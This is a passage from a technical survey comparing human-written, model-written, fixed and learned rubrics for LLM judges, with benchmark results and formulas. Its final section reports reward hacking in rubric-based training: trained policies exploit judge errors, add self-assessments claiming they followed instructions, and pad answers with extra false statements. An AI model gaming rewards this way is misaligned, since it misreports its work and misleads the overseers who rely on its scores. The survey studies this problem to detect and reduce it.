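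### RubricBench: the same judge with different criteria

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters who writes the criteria. They collected 1,147 pairs of responses with known preferences from existing datasets. The pairs covered general chat, coding, science, instruction following and safety.

The pairs were deliberately chosen to be hard, and each had to meet at least one of three conditions. The request might combine several requirements, some of them unstated. The worse response might look better because it was at least one and a half times as long, had neater formatting or sounded more confident. Or the reasoning might contain errors that a judge could miss by looking only at the final answer.

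Nine expert annotators wrote the human criteria from the request alone, without seeing the responses, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to the preferred response. Two people worked independently on each list, and a senior reviewer combined their versions and removed anything subjective or inessential. Most lists had four to six yes/no criteria.

Each judge then chose between the responses under three conditions: with no rubric, with criteria it had written from the request, and with the human criteria. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

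| Judge | Human criteria | Own criteria | Gap between human and own | No rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5 | 60.4 | 22.1 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 84.2 | 59.3 | 24.9 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.3 | 58.0 | 27.3 | 56.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.7 | 56.4 | 28.3 | 52.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.9 | 54.6 | 28.3 | 51.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.4 | 46.7 | 26.7 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 84.9 | 57.8 | 27.1 | 38.8 |

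Zhang and colleagues put the gap at 27 points. It is nearly as large for strong judges as for weak ones, so a better judge doesn't automatically write much better criteria. Writing their own criteria helped all the judges. DeepSeek gained 19 points, but the others gained only 1.6 to 6.5.

In their survey, Chen and colleagues cite the gap and warn that poor model-written criteria can be worse than none. That may happen on some tasks, but the averages here don't show it.

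The scores without a rubric are low partly because of how Zhang and colleagues chose the pairs. Two judges did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, as one would expect if the wrong response was often longer or more polished. On ordinary preferences, Roy and colleagues found that a recent model was right about 70% of the time without any rubric, so the last column is a poor guide to how judges perform on everyday pairs. The gap between own and human criteria is a fairer comparison because both conditions use the same pairs, but it too would probably shrink on easy pairs, where almost any sensible list of criteria leads to the right choice.

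A smaller experiment confirmed that the criteria were a bigger problem than the judge. On 100 of the pairs, people chose correctly 92% of the time with the human criteria but 61% with criteria written by Gemini. Gemini scored 83% with the human criteria and 54% with its own, so it did better with the human criteria than people did with Gemini's.

### More computation did not produce better criteria

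Writing more lists of criteria or revising the first one didn't help models much. When GPT-4o-mini wrote 32 lists instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, while Gemini 3 Flash's stayed at about 57%. After two rounds of revision, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy went from 46.7% to 45.7% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 58.0% to 58.2%.

More human criteria did help. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with two criteria drawn at random from the human list and 85.3% with up to eight. GPT-4o-mini rose from 64.5% to 72.7%. Zhang and colleagues present this as evidence that extra computation helps only when the criteria are sound. But the comparison isn't equal, because each extra human criterion brings new information from an expert, whereas a model asked again tends to repeat its earlier criteria. Even two human criteria chosen at random beat every number of model-written lists that Zhang and colleagues tried.

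Good criteria don't remove all errors either. In one case, the human-written list required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that one response didn't provide it, then chose that response anyway because its explanation was better.

### What the models missed and what they added

Zhang and colleagues illustrate an unstated requirement with a request to explain blockchain to one's grandparents. The request doesn't forbid jargon, but an explanation full of it would be useless to them. Such an explanation would still pass a checklist that covered only whether the response defines a blockchain and describes its uses.

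A real request from the test shows how such an omission can reverse the verdict. A user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human criteria required the response to ask for the missing rate, while the model-written criteria required a correct calculation. Using the model-written criteria, the judge rejected the response that asked for the rate and accepted one that assumed 3%.

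The omissions reduced accuracy most on safety. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly on 25.3% of the safety pairs with its own criteria, compared with 91.3% with human-written ones. In one example, a user asked for explicit content about a real celebrity. The human-written criteria required a refusal, but the model-written ones checked for the details the user had requested, so a refusal failed. Even with only about 80 safety pairs, a 66-point difference is far too large to be chance.

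Zhang and colleagues measured these faults more generally by comparing the human-written lists with those from five automatic methods: Auto-Rubric, RocketEval, CheckEval, TICK and OpenRubric. They used a model to judge whether two criteria tested the same thing.

| Method | Average number of criteria | Human criteria missed | Own criteria with no human match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 59.6% | 76.2% |
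| RocketEval | 4.4 | 64.6% | 54.1% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 46.2% | 68.7% |
| TICK | 6.3 | 73.7% | 74.1% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 52.5% | 72.6% |

CheckEval missed the fewest, perhaps because it starts from general criteria that people have chosen. Even so, it missed nearly half.

Zhang and colleagues call the figures in the last column hallucination rates, which makes them sound worse than they are. The human lists contain only essentials, usually about five. A 15-item list that covered all five once each would still have ten unmatched criteria, or 67%, and some of those ten could be reasonable. The results also depend on what counts as a match. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarity score between model-written and physician-written criteria of about 0.5 with one definition and as low as 0.1 with a stricter one.

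But a separate analysis suggests that some of the additions are harmful. Another model rated how strict each criterion was and how much the request called for it. Among model-written criteria, 13.7% were rated strict but unnecessary, compared with 8.4% of human-written ones. For example, one user wanted code to translate every possible database query from one language to another. The model-written criteria required particular software libraries, while the human-written criteria required acknowledging that covering every case was unrealistic.

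### Consistency is easier than knowledge

In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) tested GER-Eval, a procedure in which models write criteria for a kind of task, rather than a single task, and then score responses with them. The five models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 and are now old, wrote sensible criteria and often applied them consistently. For example, GPT-4o's scores with and without sample scores as a guide matched in 86% of cases on casual conversations and 92% on biomedical summaries.

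When several models applied Llama's criteria, they agreed closely on how fluent and engaging the replies in the conversations were, with alpha between 0.73 and 0.81. They agreed little on how accurate and complete the biomedical summaries were, with alpha between −0.04 and 0.16.

Human-written criteria didn't solve this. When GPT-4o used them, its scores had a correlation of 0.81 with people's scores on the conversations but only 0.14 on the biomedical summaries. Siro and colleagues conclude that models are less reliable as judges when a task depends on facts. To apply a criterion such as "covers the main findings", the judge must know which findings matter, whoever wrote the criterion. HealthBench's physicians avoided some of this difficulty by putting the required facts into the criteria.

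Newer models can supply more of those facts themselves. In October 2026, Skalnes and colleagues had three recent models, Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, write criteria for 105 HealthBench questions from the questions alone. Instead of comparing the wording of the lists, they tested what happens when a response changes. GPT-5.6 Terra answered each question, then edited its answer as little as possible so that it met every model-written criterion. A judge scored both versions on the physicians' criteria. The measure is

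$$\text{transfer} = \frac{\text{physicians' criteria met after} - \text{physicians' criteria met before}}{\text{physicians' criteria missed before}}$$

If the first answer missed five of the physicians' criteria and the edited one missed four, the transfer would be 0.2. Skalnes and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, editing answers to fail every model-written criterion and counting how many of the physicians' criteria the edited answers failed.

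Answers edited to fail the model-written criteria also failed many of the physicians' criteria. But answers edited to meet all of Qwen's criteria did no better on the physicians' criteria than before, and those edited to meet Opus 5's criteria did only slightly better.

One possible reason is that a reply can improve in many ways, and two good lists may include different improvements but the same serious faults. Editing answers to meet the physicians' criteria didn't reliably raise their scores on the model-written ones either. A developer could therefore use model-written criteria to detect when a new version of a chatbot gives worse medical advice. But if the new version meets more of those criteria, physicians may still see no improvement.

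## Do task-specific criteria judge better than a fixed list?

Criteria that a model writes for one question often miss things an expert would require, but a fixed list includes nothing specific to the question. For example, a user might ask for a dinner menu for six people, one of whom has a severe nut allergy, and get a menu that ends with a marzipan cake. If the fixed criteria are helpfulness, clarity and engagement, a careful judge would remember that marzipan contains almonds and lower the helpfulness score, but the other scores would stay high. With a task-specific criterion such as "no dish contains nuts, including ground nuts in desserts", the judge knows what to look for, and the criterion can carry enough weight to make the response fail.

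A fixed list applies the same criteria to every response, which makes scores easier to compare across prompts, models and dates, and it needs nothing extra for a new question. People can also read the whole list and correct it once. The generic list that Gunjal and colleagues tried has four criteria, while their medical training set has about 155,000 for 20,166 questions. Nobody is likely to check all of those, so mistakes such as a penalty with the wrong sign can go unnoticed.

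### Which criteria make a better training reward?

Gunjal and colleagues trained one copy of a small model on four generic criteria: a response should contain no factual errors, answer every essential part of the question, be concise, and meet the user's practical needs. They trained other copies on criteria written for each question, and these did better. They say this is because generic criteria miss what each question requires and the mistakes people commonly make on it.

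However, the models that wrote the per-question lists were given a reference answer, so a criterion could state the right dose or diagnosis. A judge using the generic list had to supply those facts itself. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from specific criteria and how much from access to the answer.

Another of their experiments comes closer to separating the two. It compares two judges that rate each response from 1 to 10. The first sees the reference answer but no criteria. The second instead reads criteria for the question, written by someone or something that had the reference answer. The table gives the trained models' scores on 1,000 HealthBench questions not used in training.

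| Training reward | Without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain overall rating | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Overall rating guided by criteria for the question | 32.0% | 35.9% |

Criteria alone added 8.1 points and a reference answer alone added 7.8. Together they added 12.0, less than the sum, so they seem to supply some of the same information. Who wrote the criteria mattered less. Physicians' lists gave 34.8%, and in a related test without reference answers, lists from six models gave between 31.1% and 34.2%.

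HealthBench may overstate this method's benefit, because it scores answers on physicians' per-question criteria, and a model trained on similar lists learns what such lists tend to reward. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, doesn't have this problem, and the gain over a plain rating there was at most 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench. The gain also varied with the judge. With the paper's own medical training set, criteria raised the trained model's score from 22.0% to 26.7% with the smallest judge, but only from 24.9% to 25.0% with one twice its size.

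*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested judges directly, without training a model on their scores. Removing the criteria lowered a judge's correlation with human ratings more than removing the reference answer did. Which of the two matters more probably depends on how much factual knowledge the task requires.

### Telling good answers from bad ones

Dhole had the same judges score physicians' answers and deliberately bad answers to HealthBench questions at four levels of rubric detail: no rubric, five fixed aspects, 37 criteria shared by many questions, and the physicians' own list of criteria for each question. The judges preferred the physician's answer most often with the per-question lists. With broader criteria, they often marked both answers as satisfactory, which produced ties.

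The bad answers made this an easy test for task-specific criteria. To produce them, a model had to answer each question while following criteria written for unrelated questions. Such an answer can be fluent and well organised but leave out most of what the user needed, and a judge with a list of those needs will notice. A more typical bad answer is on topic but gets one detail wrong, which a judge might miss with either task-specific or fixed criteria.

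*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which tests AI agents that search the web and write long research reports, compared task-specific and static criteria against expert judgment. Three experts judged reports from four agents on each of 50 tasks in Chinese. A model judge agreed with the experts about which of two reports was better 71.33% of the time when it used criteria written for the task, and 68.33% of the time when it used static criteria. Four reports make six pairs per task, or 300 in all, so the difference is about nine pairs and could be chance. The experts agreed with one another only 68.44% of the time, which makes it hard to show from their judgments that either kind of criteria is better.

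### Criteria for a whole discipline

A developer can write a list of criteria for each field, rather than one list for everything or one per question. Guo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *SurveyLens*, tried this on systems that write surveys of academic literature. They started with general aspects from earlier tests, such as structural coherence. A model then turned each aspect into more specific criteria, based on human-written surveys in each discipline. Every computer science survey gets the same criteria, whatever its topic.

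Seven computer scientists compared surveys written by different systems, and Guo and colleagues turned the scientists' choices into rankings. The table gives the correlation between these rankings and those each scoring method produced.

| What guides the judge | Outline | Content | References |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond a request for an overall score | −0.13 | −0.17 | 0.18 |
| Instructions about the discipline, without a rubric | 0.69 | −0.21 | 0.37 |
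| General aspects, equally weighted | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Criteria for the discipline, equally weighted | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Criteria for the discipline, with learned weights | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.47 |

On outlines, the rubric raises the correlation from −0.13 to 0.77, but instructions about the discipline achieve most of that gain without any list of criteria. The rubric scores 0.07 higher than general aspects, and because the benchmark covers only 11 systems, two of them swapping ranks can change the correlation by that much. On content and references, the general aspects did slightly better, although the rubric agreed with experts more often on individual pairs of reference lists (69.3% against 64.2%).

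When experts in nine other disciplines chose between criteria for their own field, criteria for another field and a generic set, they picked their own field's as the best match 85.3% of the time. Criteria can suit a field without improving the scores, though. The rubric also reached a correlation of 0.90 on outlines in those disciplines, but Guo and colleagues didn't test the general aspects there for comparison.

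The gain from choosing aspects for each question in DRPO, by Singla and colleagues, was similarly modest.

### When criteria make a judge worse

None of these comparisons shows whether a good judge needs a list of criteria. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the same judge, GPT-OSS-120B, with no criteria, with criteria it wrote itself, and with criteria learned from preference data. The table shows how often it picked the better response in each case. The broad average covers 12 scores from RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, including the three in the rows below it.

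| Test | No criteria | Self-written criteria | Learned criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench, with its deliberately hard pairs | 55.2 | 59.0 | 82.8 |
| Average on broad preference tests | 87.0 | 78.5 | 87.2 |
| Precise instructions | 67.5 | 70.2 | 81.9 |
| Difficult chat | 88.8 | 72.9 | 87.3 |
| Safety, on RewardBench 2 | 83.3 | 84.4 | 72.4 |

Self-written criteria lowered the judge's score by 8.5 points on the broad tests. Sun and colleagues argue that a model asked for criteria tends to describe a good response, when it should look for what separates two close ones. For a request to summarise an article in exactly three sentences, a model might write that the summary should be accurate, clear and complete. A three-sentence summary and a five-sentence one could both meet those criteria, and only a criterion about the number of sentences would tell them apart. *From Structure to Validity*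 (2026) similarly found that criteria can be sensible and still not produce stable verdicts that distinguish responses.

Sun and colleagues build their criteria from about 36,600 pairs of responses with known preferences. A model reads each pair and proposes criteria that distinguish the preferred response from the other, and the program merges these into a shared bank. It then learns which criteria to use for which prompts and how much each one counts. The score for a comparison between responses *A* and *B* is

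$$F(x, A, B) = \sum_{i} \alpha_i(x)\, w_i\, z_i(x, A, B)$$

Here $\alpha_i(x)$ is how relevant criterion *i* is to prompt *x*, and $w_i$ is its importance across all prompts. The judge's verdict, $z_i$, runs from −1.25 to 1.25. If the judge prefers *A* on a criterion, the verdict is 1.25 when only *A* meets it and 0.25 when both responses do. *A* wins if the total is positive.

After each round of learning, the program looks for pairs it still gets wrong or barely gets right. A model writes new responses that are plausible but inferior, and the program adds criteria that catch them. After three rounds, it freezes the bank of criteria. For a new prompt, it selects six of them before seeing any response.

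The weights mattered a great deal. With the same selection method but equal weights, accuracy on RubricBench fell from 82.8% to 64.3%. *LMUnit* (2024) had similarly reported that general criteria with learned weights clearly beat criteria written for each query. In Gunjal and colleagues' training runs, by contrast, removing the importance labels changed the result from 37.2% to 38.8%. The difference may arise because criteria from a shared bank vary more in how well they suit the prompt than criteria written for it.

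On RubricBench, the judge got 83.1% of pairs right with human-written criteria and nearly as many with the learned ones, but the two lists led to different outcomes on 26.8% of pairs. In one pair, a user had asked for a polished version of a self-introduction. With the learned criteria, the judge favoured a response that gave advice in neat bullet points, because the bank had no criterion for whether a response did what the user asked, while the human-written list required a revised text.

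### When are criteria worth adding?

A list of criteria helps most when the judge would otherwise miss something. Without one, the judge got just over half of RubricBench's hard pairs right, so even a mediocre list could help. On the broad tests, it was already right 87% of the time, and with a mediocre list it mostly replaced sound judgements with worse ones. The broad rubrics in PReMISE, by Roy and colleagues, predicted general preferences no better than using no rubric.

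Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, tested a way to decide case by case whether to use a checklist. They ran each of eight judges ten times on each question without one. If a judge's verdicts conflicted, they gave it a checklist for that question. Otherwise, they kept the original verdict.

This selective use of checklists made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist method when judges compared two responses, and in none of the 48 when they scored responses one at a time. Many of the pairs came from LLMBar, a test that includes responses designed to mislead model judges. On that test, six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist. The judges are now old, but the procedure is easy to repeat with newer ones. It can't detect a judge that is consistently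 wrong, as could happen with the marzipan cake.

### Why scores from different lists are hard to compare

A chatbot that meets two of five criteria on tax questions could still be better than one that meets four of five on recipes, because its criteria may have been harder. Bagaria and colleagues could partly predict a judge's verdicts from the wording of the criteria, and they conclude that a rubric's difficulty depends on its wording as well as on the task.

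Differences in difficulty between criteria matter less when two models answer the same prompts and are judged on the same lists, since a hard criterion is then hard for both. Scores are harder to compare when the prompts differ or someone rewrites the lists between tests. A fixed list only partly solves this, because the same criterion can be harder to meet on some prompts than on others. For example, "Contains no factual errors" is easier to meet in a reply about boiling eggs than in one about inheritance tax.

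Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, estimate difficulty with item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different tests. It treats each criterion as an exam question and each AI system as a student. The probability that a system meets a criterion is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the system's ability, *b* is the criterion's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the criterion separates strong systems from weak ones. With *a* = 1, a system of ability 1 has an 88% chance of meeting a criterion of difficulty −1 and a 27% chance of meeting one of difficulty 2. Its raw score would therefore drop by about 60 points if it moved from an easy list to a hard one, with no change in the system.

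To estimate these values, Chen and colleagues need responses from several systems to the same prompts. A criterion that only the strongest systems meet gets a high difficulty. In five of six sets of responses, the data didn't justify giving each criterion its own value of *a*, so the difficulty estimates are more trustworthy than the estimates of *a*.

The same model can be used to choose which criteria to keep. The information a criterion provides about a system is $a^2P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the system's chance of meeting it. With $a = 1$, this peaks at 0.25 when the chance is 50% and falls below 0.05 when it is 95%. The program builds a short list by repeatedly adding the criterion that contributes the most new information. On financial decision tasks, it needed 49 criteria to come close to a ranking based on other criteria, while random selection needed 131. On tasks about evidence, it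 needed 28 and random selection needed 51.

### Lenient judges and unclear criteria

Judges also differ in leniency. Chen and colleagues propose correcting for this when judges vote on whether a criterion is clear enough to apply consistently. For example, if a lenient judge approves 95% of clear criteria and 60% of unclear ones, its approval multiplies the odds that a criterion is clear by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. A stricter judge that approves 80% of clear criteria and 5% of unclear ones multiplies the odds by 16, so its approval counts for much more. Estimating these rates requires human labels, and Chen and colleagues did not include the correction in their experiments.

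They used a simpler filter, which scores each criterion by how often all the judges agree:

$$\hat{q} = \frac{1 + \text{responses on which all judges agree}}{2 + \text{responses judged}}$$

The strictest version keeps criteria that score at least 0.8. With ten responses, the judges must agree on at least nine for a criterion to be kept, which gives it a score of 10/12, or 0.83. Agreement on eight gives a score of only 0.75.

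On a set of legal tasks, this raised agreement with human labels from 0.604 to 0.743, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But the second figure covers only the criteria that were kept, which may be the easy ones. A criterion about whether a legal argument is persuasive might cause disagreement because it requires judgement. Han and Kim found that rewording criteria to make judges agree didn't bring the judges' scores closer to people's, which is another reason to be cautious about using agreement as a guide.

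The filter also left model judges more lenient than people. On the legal tasks, model judges marked 55.6% to 62.9% of criteria as met, while people marked 47.1%. The filter needs at least three judges, and it brought no gain on HealthBench, where there were two.

### Combining general and specific criteria

A mixed rubric keeps a few general criteria for every prompt and adds specific ones. HealthBench does this with its consensus criteria and the criteria for each conversation. Du and colleagues group the specific criteria under four general dimensions, scoring every research report on comprehensiveness, depth, following instructions and readability. For each task, the judge sets a weight for each dimension, then writes weighted criteria within it. If depth has a weight of 0.4 and a criterion makes up half of depth, that criterion determines 0.2 of the total score. Du and colleagues fixed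 the dimensions in advance because criteria written from scratch could stray from what they meant to assess.

The shared names make results look more comparable than they are, because "depth" stands for different criteria in each task. Du and colleagues deal with some of this by scoring a reference report on the same criteria:

$$\text{final score} = \frac{\text{report's score}}{\text{report's score} + \text{reference's score}}$$

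If a report scores 8 and the reference 9, the result is 0.47, and it stays the same if harsher criteria halve both scores. But a weak reference report would raise every agent's score on that task. All the references came from Google's Gemini research agent, which also came first in the test with Gemini as the judge, so a shared style may have helped it.

*DREAM* (2026), another test of research agents, reports fixed and adaptive measures separately. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, three agents scored within 0.7 points of one another on writing quality, a fixed measure, but ranged from 40.6 to 63.7 on one adaptive measure. Some other fixed measures separated the agents even more widely. The agents' ranking stayed largely the same across three judges.

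A developer can also keep the criteria fixed and adapt only their weights. Chen and colleagues sort tasks into four types and weight the criteria differently for each. For example, actionable advice counts five times as much when the user has a decision to make. Scores with these weights and scores with equal weights had the same correlation, 0.8833, with a human ranking of systems for financial research.

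### Matching the list to the use

Task-specific lists work well for comparing models if every model answers the same prompts and the lists and the judge stay unchanged. But when a company tracks its chatbot's quality from month to month, its users' questions keep changing, so a few fixed criteria give a steadier trend. Task-specific criteria can help explain a drop. The company would also have to rescore some old responses whenever it changed the judge.

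Comparability matters less in the kind of training that Gunjal and colleagues used, because it compares each response only with others scored on the same criteria. Their results favour criteria written for each question, preferably from a reliable reference answer, and the support is strongest in medicine and science, where such answers exist.

A strong judge may choose best between two ordinary replies with no list of criteria, or with a list learned from preferences. Asking the judge to write its own criteria makes more sense for hard cases, especially those with precise instructions.

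Safety is a reason to keep some criteria fixed for every use. The learned criteria lowered the judge's accuracy by 10.9 points on the safety part of RewardBench 2 and by 8.6 points on the safety part of the original RewardBench. If a selector leaves out a safety criterion because the prompt looks harmless, the judge has no instruction to check for danger, so it is safer to apply that criterion to every response.

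## How can a model score higher on a rubric while answering worse?

Suppose a user asks how to treat a burn from a hot pan, and one criterion is that the response says to take off any rings before the finger swells. A judge may mistakenly give credit for this to a response that never mentions rings. The rubric can also have gaps. A response might meet every criterion and then add that butter soothes burns, which is bad advice but doesn't lower the score if no criterion covers it.

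In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured these two problems separately. They had stronger judges apply the same rubric to find the original judge's errors, and had those stronger judges assess responses without the rubric to find what it missed.

### Four training runs and a panel

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and now old model, in two runs on 12,519 medical questions and two on 19,806 science questions. For each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, which is stronger and more expensive. The criteria came from RubricHub, where models write the rubrics. In the exploit test by Roy and colleagues, the attacking model was given the criterion, but here Qwen was given only the questions and had to learn from its rewards.

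The reference panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. It scored the policy's responses on the same criteria as the training judge, but training did not use its scores. If the training judge's score rises and the panel's doesn't, the difference must come from how they apply the criteria.

On the original model's responses, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both subjects. In 10.3% of its medical verdicts, GPT-4o-mini marked a criterion as met when the panel did not. The panel found that the original model met only about a quarter of the medical criteria, so these errors were a large share of the credit GPT-4o-mini gave, even before training began.

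### Credit for criteria the response did not meet

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues scored the policy's responses to 300 test questions in each subject. They looked at the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited 25 steps earlier, because these show what the training has just taught. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel judges reject:

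$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, n_k\, r_k}{\sum_k w_k\, n_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion *k*, $n_k$ is 1 if the credit is new, and $r_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the training judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and all three panel judges reject four of them, the rate is 40%. A credit that only two of the three reject doesn't count as rejected.

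| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel did not find about two thirds of the improvements the policy appeared to have just made. The panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising. The share of apparent improvements that the panel did not find also rose by about 25 points for versions of the policy with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem isn't limited to very small models.

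The rate may rise because the policy is getting better at fooling the judge, or because real improvements are running out and errors make up more of the remaining new credits. Either way, the policy learns less that is useful from the later rewards.

HealthBench provided a check outside the training data. When GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, was used in training, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. The policy trained with the weak judge still ended above its starting score, but more than half of its training came after the peak.

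The panel can also be wrong, because its members are models. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with about 3,200 pass-or-fail verdicts from human experts in each subject, using a measure that is 100 when a grader identifies every pass and every failure. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80, which is close to the panel members' 79.4 to 81.3. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. When the panel rejects a credit that GPT-OSS-120B gave, either could therefore be right, and some of the 15% to 28% may be ordinary disagreement between equally good graders. The rise under GPT-4o-mini is harder to dismiss, because the HealthBench scores came from another judge and also fell late in training.

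### Three kinds of judge error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases from the four runs in which the judge gave credit when it shouldn't have. They had one model describe why each error happened and another sort the descriptions into three main kinds. The table's examples of these errors are invented and continue the question about the burn.

| Kind of error | Share of cases | Criterion | What the response says |
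|---|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts part of a requirement | 36.0% | Says to cool the burn under running water for 20 minutes and to take off any rings | Explains the cooling but never mentions rings |
| The judge infers something the response doesn't state | 34.6% | Says not to put ice on the burn | Recommends cool water and never mentions ice |
| The judge accepts something related but less exact | 29.4% | Says to see a doctor if the burn is larger than the user's hand | Says to see a doctor if the burn is serious |

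The judge's instructions already said to give credit only when a response met every part of a criterion, but this did not prevent credit for partly met criteria. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type of error were nearly the same. Stronger models can make these errors too. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a criterion that required code to combine similar tests. GPT-5.4, a member of the panel, gave credit because the code combined some of them, although other repetitive tests remained.

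*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested for such errors by taking 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and having GPT-5.5 remove whatever met it, leaving only the generic statements. As judges, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead removed only the generic statements, the judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. Deleting the required content made some difference, but much less than it should have. Some responses may never have deserved credit, which would leave little to delete, but giving them credit would also be a judge error.

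In one example, a patient with a stent asks how often to have check-ups and whether that depends on the region. One criterion requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it credit for asking.

A single wrongly credited criterion can reverse what the policy learns from a response. Suppose four responses to a question deserve scores of 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4. The average is 0.5, so training should make the last two less likely. If the judge wrongly credits the third response with a criterion worth 0.3, its score rises to 0.7 and the average to 0.575. The third response now has the highest score, so training makes it more likely.

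### How a policy finds the errors

A judge's error rate poorly predicts how much harm its errors will do. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of faulty rewards, many of them about mathematics and code, and conclude that errors matter most when the policy can learn to trigger them. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and the policy still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. In another, the checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and the policy ended with 0.6% of its answers correct, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker.

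A policy can trigger mistakes like those in the burn examples. If the judge tends to accept "see a doctor if it's serious" for any criterion about when to seek help, the policy can put that phrase in every medical response and earn credit without learning any thresholds.

Researchers rarely know a judge's weaknesses beforehand, so it is hard to tell when a model starts exploiting them. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore planted weaknesses themselves. They trained Qwen3-4B on ordinary rubric scores plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the response had a chosen feature: particular words, a blessing, praise of itself or a set format. They tried each feature on two datasets, and the model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs.

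Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start sooner when good responses already had the feature more often than bad ones, probably because training would then have spread the feature even without the bonus. Training without a bonus raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. A bonus of 0.5 is probably much larger than most natural biases, so these runs show how exploitation develops but not how common it is.

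Similar behavior has appeared without a planted bonus. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) tested several trained policies on 541 prompts with precise instructions. One policy, trained on the Rubric-ARM reward, ended 133 responses with a summary or self-assessment, including 56 with a claim that the response had followed the instructions. It broke 63% of the instructions about capital letters, often because of text it added around the answer. A policy trained on a different rubric reward ended only 17 responses this way, so rubric training doesn't always produce this behavior.

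### A correct judge and an incomplete rubric

A better training judge reduces these errors, but it can't penalise faults that no criterion mentions. To look for such faults, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare responses to 500 questions from the original model and the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

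The judges without the rubric also rated both models from 1 to 7:

| Dimension | Original model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The responses covered more of what the questions called for, but they grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more false statements.

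Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, repeated this kind of training with a different judge and published some of the resulting answers. When asked whether allergies can cause a cough, the trained model answered, wished the user well and signed off. It then added a list of warning signs, signed off again and repeated the whole answer in more detail. On a physics problem, it correctly calculated the work done by a force as 2π, but then added a verification step that wrongly called the force conservative, which would make the work zero. This answer would meet a criterion that requires the correct result, despite the false claim.

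Training with the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, lowered the overall rating by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the declines were less than half as large, at 0.95 and 0.31 points. Even so, the best of the four policies won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original model.

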